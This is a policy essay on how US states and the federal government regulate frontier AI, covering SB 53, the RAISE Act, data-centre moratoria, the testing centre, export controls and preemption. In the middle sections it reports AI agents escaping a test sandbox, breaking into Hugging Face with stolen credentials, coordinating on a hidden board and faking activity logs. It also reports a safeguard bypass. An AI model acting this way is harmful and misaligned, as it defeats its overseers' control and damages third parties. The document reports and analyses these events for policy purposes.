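A state can set conditions on the AI it buys for its own agencies. Courts give states wide freedom to choose their suppliers, so these rules are legally safe. The rules protect the state's own systems, but a developer that earns nearly all its revenue elsewhere can turn the contract down.

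A state has more influence over a company that has its headquarters there. OpenAI began as a charity in California, where the attorney general supervises charitable assets. When OpenAI reorganized as a for-profit company in 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta negotiated concessions. According to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), OpenAI agreed to prioritize safety and to stay in California. Bonta did not need an AI statute to do this, but few developers started as charities.

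State courts also hear claims from people injured by AI. According to a summary by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the plaintiffs in a suit over the suicide of Zane Shamblin, a ChatGPT user, argue that OpenAI designed the product negligently, failed to warn users and competed unfairly by offering what amounted to unlicensed therapy. Such suits make careless design more expensive. They work poorly against a catastrophe because the company could not pay for the damage, as with a nuclear accident.

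No state can control where a model goes once it leaves the developer. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are a file that someone can copy and run anywhere. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote the state's frontier AI law, told Mission Local that anyone can already download countless open models, many of them from overseas. A state can punish a local developer for letting its weights leak, but it cannot recall the copies. It also has little power over a foreign developer with no office or assets in the country.

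### Data centers

Cities and counties decide what companies can build within their borders, and some have stopped approving data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025 after a developer proposed a data center near the city's drinking-water wells. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion in projects that opponents blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. That total includes projects affected by lawsuits, refused permits and withdrawn applications as well as moratoria, and the delayed projects may still open.

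These moratoria have little to do with AI safety. Residents mostly object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills, and would have the same objections to a data center that stored videos.

Local refusals may also move computing rather than reduce it. In August 2025 Tucson's city council unanimously refused to annex the site of a large proposed data center. Annexation would have given the project city water. The developer kept the site and switched to a cooling system that needed far less water. If local opposition stopped 20 percent of planned projects nationwide and developers built nine in ten of those elsewhere, the country would lose only 2 percent of its planned capacity. The real shares are uncertain, but developers have good reason to build elsewhere, because companies can train a model far from its users.

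Data center moratoria in many states could slow the growth of computing, especially if sites with enough electricity are already scarce. They would slow medical research and office software along with frontier training, and they might send some projects abroad. A state could get more safety by making permits for data centers that store frontier model weights conditional on guards, access controls and inspections, which would make theft harder. A developer that disliked the conditions could still choose another state.

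### Three similar laws

California, New York and Illinois have instead put duties on the developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in 2026. Only California's law has much of a record, because it took effect first.

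Most duties in all three apply to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the computing threshold in October 2025.

The laws aim at catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

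SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, decides whether a model is safe enough to release or to use heavily inside the company, protects model weights and responds to incidents. When it releases a new model, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about each new model and reporting serious incidents.

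| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Required |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regular filings on who owns the company | No | Yes | Yes |
| General power for an agency to write detailed rules | No | Yes | No |
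| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |

The table draws on comparisons by the Future of Privacy Forum and CSIS. The three texts match closely on what a developer must write down and publish, but differ most on whether anyone outside the company must check it. Early versions of the New York and California bills required outside review, but legislators removed the requirement from both. If the federal government adopts an adequate standard for reporting incidents, California can let developers follow that instead of its own, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

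Late amendments weakened SB 53 in several other ways. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made companies' assessments of internal risks confidential.

SB 53 also preempts local law, cancelling any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco can ban facial recognition in its own police department, but it cannot set such rules for OpenAI and Anthropic, both headquartered there. If Massachusetts had had a similar law for genetic research in 1976, Cambridge could not have halted Harvard's experiments. California lawmakers who object to federal preemption have done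 much the same to their own cities, though they replaced local rules with a state one.

### What SB 53 has produced

SB 53 has changed what companies publish less than its requirements might suggest. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that the major developers had already chosen to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. The main change is that California can now penalize a large developer for breaking its published commitments or making misleading statements about them.

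But each company still writes those commitments itself. xAI's framework of August 2025, which predates the law, was unusually thin. Its main numerical test for loss of control was that a model should lie less than half the time on a benchmark that measures honesty under pressure. SB 53 requires a company to explain how it sets such thresholds but sets no minimum for how strict they must be, so even xAI's threshold might comply.

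California's law gives companies' safety promises legal force, but it also lets a company lower its standards later, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development at certain danger points.

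The first public complaint came within six weeks, in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. The group argued that this rating required extra safeguards to keep the model from acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. If a company writes its own legal duties vaguely, it has an easy defense when accused of breaking them. No publicly known penalty has been imposed under SB 53, in this case or any other.

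Outsiders cannot tell how many incidents developers have reported. CalMatters (2025) noted that the public cannot get the reports through records requests and that legislators may receive redacted copies. The state's first anonymized summary is due by January 1, 2027, according to the National Law Review. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

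Employees could fill part of this gap, because SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain workers who report a catastrophic danger or a violation. The protection covers only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an ordinary engineer who reports a problem may not be protected under this law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported criticism that the late amendments had left too few people eligible.

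### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of models it was testing, and state officials read SB 53 as not requiring a report. According to KQED, OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing so. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated network whose only route outside was a service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, apparently to look for information that would help them with the test.

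Mission Local reported that about 1,200 AI agents running on these models had found a hidden message board where they could communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It lasted about two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that the agents got into five customer datasets, but that Hugging Face found no damage to the models and applications it hosts. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI knew its own test was responsible.

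On August 10 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to model weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
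- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Nobody was hurt in July, which rules out the first and third, and the damage was far from catastrophic. The law therefore did not cover a serious failure that happened to do limited damage, which is the kind of event regulators most need to hear about.

Snow's conclusion is less obvious for the fourth kind, deception. The law excludes deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported that this exclusion covers the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking of other systems, not deception of OpenAI. In late August, after Snow had testified, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. A regulator could reasonably treat that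 as deceiving the developer, though it would still have to show that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

Wiener believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. It would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. Developers would also have had to report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in ways nobody had requested and this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Wiener is probably right that this rule would have required a report of the attack. Whether the audits would have prevented it is much less clear, since an auditor could easily have missed a flaw that OpenAI itself did not know about.

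An audit required by law could cover more than the outside investigation did, including OpenAI's own conduct. METR and Redwood could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether the company had responded properly. They had to accept those limits because OpenAI was free to refuse them access.

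In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. It wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company proposed to define these incidents as conduct that could defeat another company's security and expose its confidential information. This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face. It would exclude an escape in which agents took over OpenAI's own computers but harmed nobody else, though that escape is arguably the more important warning.

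### California's lawsuit

Several states responded using existing laws. In August, 15 states jointly demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In a letter quoted by City & State PA (2026), they said OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. Alabama has no frontier AI law, but it issued a subpoena that month (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

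California opened a formal investigation, served its own subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office lists two legal grounds on its title page, and SB 53 is not one of them. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is public nuisance, an old doctrine against activities that endanger a community.

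Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. The complaint also describes similar attacks discovered later, including some on foreign government health databases. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but it told Bonta's investigators that there had been more than 80, according to Xinhua. No court has yet tested the allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

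SB 53 could still matter to the case. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If those policies were part of its published framework, breaking them would violate SB 53, and the Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over business practices that violate other statutes.

The possible penalty depends on which law the state sues under. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and Bonta sued two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be about $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. At SB 53's maximum, 80 violations would cost $80 million. But courts can count violations of the Unfair Competition Law differently. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic implants, counting each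 misleading item as a separate violation. OpenAI's statements about safety reached a very large audience, so a court could count far more than 80 violations.

Bonta is also asking for a court order that would make OpenAI change how it tests models, which would be more useful than a fine. The order could require better isolation and monitoring, which SB 53 does not specify. But it would bind only OpenAI, and a judge would be writing technical rules during a dispute.

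Other states have also used general law in this way. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT users. The Florida Attorney General's Office called this the first such suit by a state in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The suit relies on deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraud and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). By November at least eight states were suing over the chatbot. The federal bills that would have displaced state frontier laws exempted laws of general application, so suits like these could probably have gone ahead even if the bills had passed.

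General laws are limited because a state normally uses them after something has gone wrong and because they give a developer little advance notice of what it must do. Still, the strongest state action against a frontier developer so far relied on statutes that do not mention AI, and it came about four months after the incident.

### Do states have the capacity?

Opponents of state regulation doubt that states can understand or supervise the technology. California sends incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which usually handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. The state learned of the July attack from the companies rather than detecting it itself. The complaint says OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted letters.

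How much expertise a state needs depends on what its law requires. To enforce SB 53's ban on misleading statements, lawyers must compare what a company said with what it did, which state attorneys general routinely do in consumer cases. The complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers besides Bonta. To decide whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, a state would need scientists, computing and probably classified information that it doesn't have.

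Illinois tries to avoid this problem by making developers hire outside auditors. But the state does not license the auditors, and no Illinois agency has general power to write detailed rules for them, so the law leaves important choices to the companies and auditors. An audit could mean that the auditor reads the safety framework, interviews a few managers and confirms that the company follows its own procedures, or that the auditor runs its own tests on the models and inspects the sandbox.

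A developer that chooses and pays its auditor has a reason to prefer a less demanding audit. American financial auditing had a similar problem before 2002, when Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Illinois could still get something from weak audits, because an auditor who puts false conclusions in writing risks being sued. But Illinois needs the more demanding kind to learn whether a sandbox works.

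New York has better tools for this. Its law lets the Department of Financial Services, which already examines banks and insurance companies, write detailed rules. The department could define what a useful incident report contains and update that definition as models change. It will still have to hire people who understand frontier models, in competition with companies that pay far more.

States could share that cost. If New York's staff worked out how to examine a developer's safety tests, Illinois and California could adopt the method, since their laws cover mostly the same companies. Sharing incident reports would be harder. SB 53 lets California pass them to its own agencies and the federal government, but officials must first weigh trade secrets and security.

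### Can a state regulate developers elsewhere?

Another objection is that these laws are unconstitutional because they govern conduct in other states. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states. Courts have inferred from this that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law.

*National Pork Producers v. Ross*, the 2023 case on California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, makes this objection much weaker. Farmers in other states argued that the ban in effect dictated how they raised their animals, because meat from one pig can end up in many states. All nine justices refused to hold that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it has large practical effects elsewhere. The ban applied equally to farmers in and outside California and covered only pork sold in the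 state.

The frontier laws share the first feature, since a developer in San Francisco has the same duties as one in Seattle. Large companies can't claim that a rule discriminates against other states just because it applies to large companies. *Ross* suggests that California can attach conditions to the sale of a model in the state, even if the developer then has to change the model everywhere.

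But the farmers lost only 5 to 4, and six justices accepted that courts may still weigh a law's burden on interstate trade against its local benefits. Four of those six thought the farmers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. SB 53 is fairly safe under this standard, because writing and publishing a framework costs a large developer very little. The $2 billion test in the earlier example, which one state imposed on a model sold nationwide, would be more likely to be struck down.

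A state also has a weaker legal basis for regulating something that never enters the state. New York's law covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention California. This makes no difference to OpenAI, which is based there, but it could matter to a Texas company that trained a model in Texas and used it only inside its own offices. *Ross* distinguished an older case about a state law that reached transactions with no connection to the state, and California courts normally presume that the state's laws stop at its borders, so they would probably read SB 53 as not covering that company. The unreleased models that may be most dangerous could therefore also be the hardest for an outside state to regulate.

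The more serious constitutional threat may come from the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech. In December 2025 xAI sued over California's law on training-data summaries, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

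SB 53 is less vulnerable to the trade-secret complaint because developers may redact their trade secrets. It is more vulnerable to a free speech challenge because it makes companies publish their views on which catastrophes their models might cause and how likely they are. California would argue that these are factual disclosures about a dangerous product, like a warning label. Requiring a precaution, such as Illinois's audits or a secure sandbox, raises fewer speech problems, but it costs developers more and so is somewhat easier to attack under *Ross*.

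## Would the federal government act if it alone could?

Congress could regulate a frontier developer in any state, and could give federal regulators the scientists and classified intelligence that states lack. But a single national rule makes people safer only if federal officials use those advantages. So far they have a small testing center and no statute on frontier AI. Yet in June 2026 they forced one of the world's most capable models off the market three days after its release.

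### A testing center without powers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the closest thing to a federal regulator of frontier models. It belongs to NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory, which has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its staff test models for dangerous capabilities under agreements with the developers. According to CSIS, Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed them in spring 2026. The center cannot require a company to hand over a model or delay a release.

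The center also has little money. In a letter asking for more, U.S. House members (2026) put its share of NIST's $55 million for AI research at $10 million. The administration's 2027 request would raise the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million, according to slides from NIST, while cutting NIST's laboratory programs as a whole from about $844 million to $729 million. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported that Representative Obernolte thinks the center needs close to $100 million a year. His draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorized that sum, but Congress would still have had to appropriate it.

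The center has also become less independent. In June 2026 Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told the center to stop publishing its test findings. He praised the center's public comparisons of Chinese and American models and asked that its research continue to be published (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). By November the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that a White House office had asked the center's officials to report to it informally.

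### Bullock's case for building capacity early

Bullock, who opposed the June draft's broad preemption, thinks the center's weakness is a reason to start strengthening it at once. He argues in five steps:

1. AI may have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two.
2. If it does, the country may need demanding regulation.
3. The federal government will almost certainly have to do that work, because it has far more expertise and money than any state, and the Constitution and ordinary practice leave national security to it.
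4. Nobody can build the necessary skill in days or even months.
5. The federal government should therefore start building it now.

The EPA is an established regulator and still missed its deadlines for evaluating chemicals, which supports the claim about time. A new agency for frontier AI would probably start even more slowly.

But this argument, like the security argument for preemption, supports a strong federal role rather than an exclusive one, because federal officials can learn to test models while state laws stay in force. The federal advantage in money and expertise is also partly hypothetical, since Congress has given the center so little of either.

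Bullock's best evidence for federal regulation is that Congress can let an agency write detailed, binding rules, a process called rulemaking. The June draft would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for safety frameworks and for model cards, which describe a model's abilities and test results. A company could then not have complied by publishing a vague framework, as it can in California. The center could also have revoked auditors' licenses, policed their conflicts of interest and decided what an audit must include.

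Illinois, by contrast, tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for frontier models. New York's financial regulator can write rules, but Bullock doubts it could supervise California software companies as precisely as the Commerce Department could.

Federal rules have limits too. The draft would have let the center penalize a developer for failing to hire an auditor, but Bullock found no clear power to make the developer fix what the auditor found. The center might have tried to create that power by regulation, but it could have lost in court, because judges have become skeptical of agencies that read their powers broadly. An agency head who doesn't want strict rules can also write weak ones or none. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns.

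### Voluntary review of new models

Until spring 2026, the Trump administration dealt with frontier AI mainly by trying to displace state laws. Its attitude changed in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and limited access to it. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, then spoke of a possible order to ensure that such models were "proven safe" before release.

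The order Trump signed on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), was much milder. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. The law and policy site Just Security pointed out that a president could not have imposed licensing without statutory authority.

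Officials settled the details in August but did not publish them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the plan, reported that it excluded open models and did not clearly define a "state-of-the-art" model or a national security risk. Several officials would share the review. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

Even if every developer takes part, the review will miss some dangers. The order's tests measure hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at biology might not qualify for review. The order also doesn't cover how a company isolates a model during its own tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during such a test, before any release.

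### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 went to a few partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before any foreign national used either model, even inside the United States.

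Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. The department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted all the controls on June 30. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

The severity of the bypass is still disputed. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code exploiting one of them. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but it named the models, so others can check the claim. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, and promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

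The order's legal basis was weak. The department sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a license. It normally uses such letters to control shipments such as chip-making equipment to China. This one cited a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. *Mayer Brown's Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note, found no precedent for using those grounds to restrict every foreign person.

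It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a user sends a question and receives an answer but never gets the model's weights or source code. In advisory opinions from 2009 to 2014, the department treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote use, which suggests that the department lacks it now.

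The government's best reply is that access to a model gives away some of the technology, because a rival could train a copy on enough of the model's answers. But export rules let companies share a program's compiled code with foreigners in the United States, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on June 23 but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court settled the matter, so the department could send a similar letter at any time.

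### Acting without a statute

The June order is good evidence that federal officials will act against a frontier model when they see a security threat. They also acted much faster than any state has. California sued OpenAI about four months after the Hugging Face attack and still has no court order.

But the officials had to use a law designed for another problem. The order restricted only foreigners, though an American criminal could exploit a flaw in Fable 5 just as easily. Everyone else lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. A company able to check passports could have kept offering Americans a model with the same flaw.

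The order also gave Anthropic no public standard to meet, no hearing and no deadline for the government's decision. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) warned that without broader rules on AI safety, the Commerce Department might have only "one-off, private directives" to use. Bullock concluded that Congress should legislate whether or not this order was wise. Anthropic asked for strong regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

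On June 26 OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval of a general release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that a "voluntary" program works like licensing if companies have just seen what may happen to one that displeases the government. That seems right, although OpenAI might have agreed anyway. The arrangement has the main drawback of licensing, delay, but lacks the published criteria and right of appeal that a licensing statute would normally include.

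### Did state laws bring the federal bills?

J.R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman made an argument like Hills's about climate policy in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation* (2007). They said that companies opposed to all regulation start to want a federal law once states act, because they fear inconsistent or stricter state rules and can still bargain over the federal terms.

Household appliances fit the theory well. After California and other states set efficiency standards, manufacturers supported a 1987 federal law that set national standards and displaced most state ones. Climate policy fits less well, because demand from industry did not lead to a law. Several large companies asked for a national limit on greenhouse gases in 2007, and the House passed a bill to set one in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it.

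The clearest sign of state influence on federal frontier AI legislation is its wording. Bullock found that the June draft took some of its transparency provisions almost verbatim from California's SB 53. The sponsors of its successor, the FRONTIER Act, also presented it as a way to avoid differing state laws. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026), the California Democrat Scott Peters said he preferred uniform standards to a "fifty-state patchwork".

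As with the city bans, shared wording does not show why the drafters acted, and the timing points to another cause:

| When | What had happened | What federal politicians proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | States were passing AI laws, including two on frontier models | A moratorium on state AI laws, with no federal safety duties |
| March 2026 | SB 53 was in force | A White House framework that left out frontier safety |
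| June 2026 | Anthropic had announced Mythos | Voluntary testing, and a draft bill with audits and incident reports |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents had escaped a test | The FRONTIER Act, with similar safety duties |

When state laws were the main new development, their opponents asked for preemption and offered almost nothing in return. Safety duties appeared in a leading federal proposal only after Mythos was announced. Bullock reports that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner for a preemption bill, and that Lori Trahan said she joined him because of the announcement. Their *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is dated June 2, the day Trump signed his order on voluntary review. A month and a half later, the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin cited that week's news of an AI system's escape as a reason to pass the FRONTIER Act.

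State laws probably still mattered. Obernolte wanted to displace them, which gave him a reason to accept duties that Trahan sought. They also gave the drafters provisions that large companies were already following. Without state laws, Mythos might have led only to the voluntary program. The evidence supports a modest version of DeShazo and Freeman's theory, in which state laws shaped the federal bills but a frightening new capability made the bills urgent. None of the bills has passed, so the theory's main prediction for AI is still unconfirmed.

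### One point of failure or divided responsibility

The halt in the testing center's published findings is a small example of why people might want states to keep their powers as insurance. The whole country stopped getting the findings at once, but SB 53 still required large developers to publish summaries of their own risk assessments. Those summaries are a poor substitute for independent tests, but the White House could not stop them with an instruction.

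Excessive federal power is as real a danger as federal inaction. The Center for American Progress points out that under secret rules, a president could give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened. But when the administration issued the June order, it was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had labeled a supply chain risk. Without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether officials were responding to danger or retaliating against the company.

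Keeping the states involved has drawbacks too. The June 2 order lets officials share the NSA's classified assessments with developers and researchers but does not mention state regulators, so a state could write rules without knowing the most important facts. When several governments receive incident reports, each may assume another is handling the problem.

Giving the federal government sole authority would not necessarily fix this. The June 2 order divided the work among the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, in consultation with others, and ten days later the Commerce Department acted through export controls. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*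 (2026) reported that the administration also planned that month to move three senior officials from the testing center to the White House because of coordination problems.

Suppose good federal regulation is worth 100, and there is a 60 percent chance of getting it if only the federal government may act. The expected value is 60. Now suppose states may act too, and the chance of federal regulation stays the same. If the federal government fails to act, there is an 80 percent chance that states provide protection worth 40. The expected value rises to 72.8.

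That assumes state laws do not make federal action less likely. They might, perhaps because companies refuse to support a federal law that leaves state rules in force. Shared authority is worse if this lowers the chance of good federal regulation below about 41 percent. States may also tend to fail when Washington does, since the same companies lobby both. If their chance of acting in that case were only 40 percent, the break-even point would be about 52 percent.

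The case for exclusive federal power is strongest if Congress would pass a good federal law only with preemption. Thune and Cruz are leading Senate talks that would trade preemption for federal safety duties, which suggests that this may be so. But some House bills leave stronger state laws in force, which suggests that some members of both parties would accept a federal law without full preemption. Neither approach has produced a law yet. Until one does, displacing state rules would leave the public dependent on a voluntary review and whatever other powers officials can improvise.
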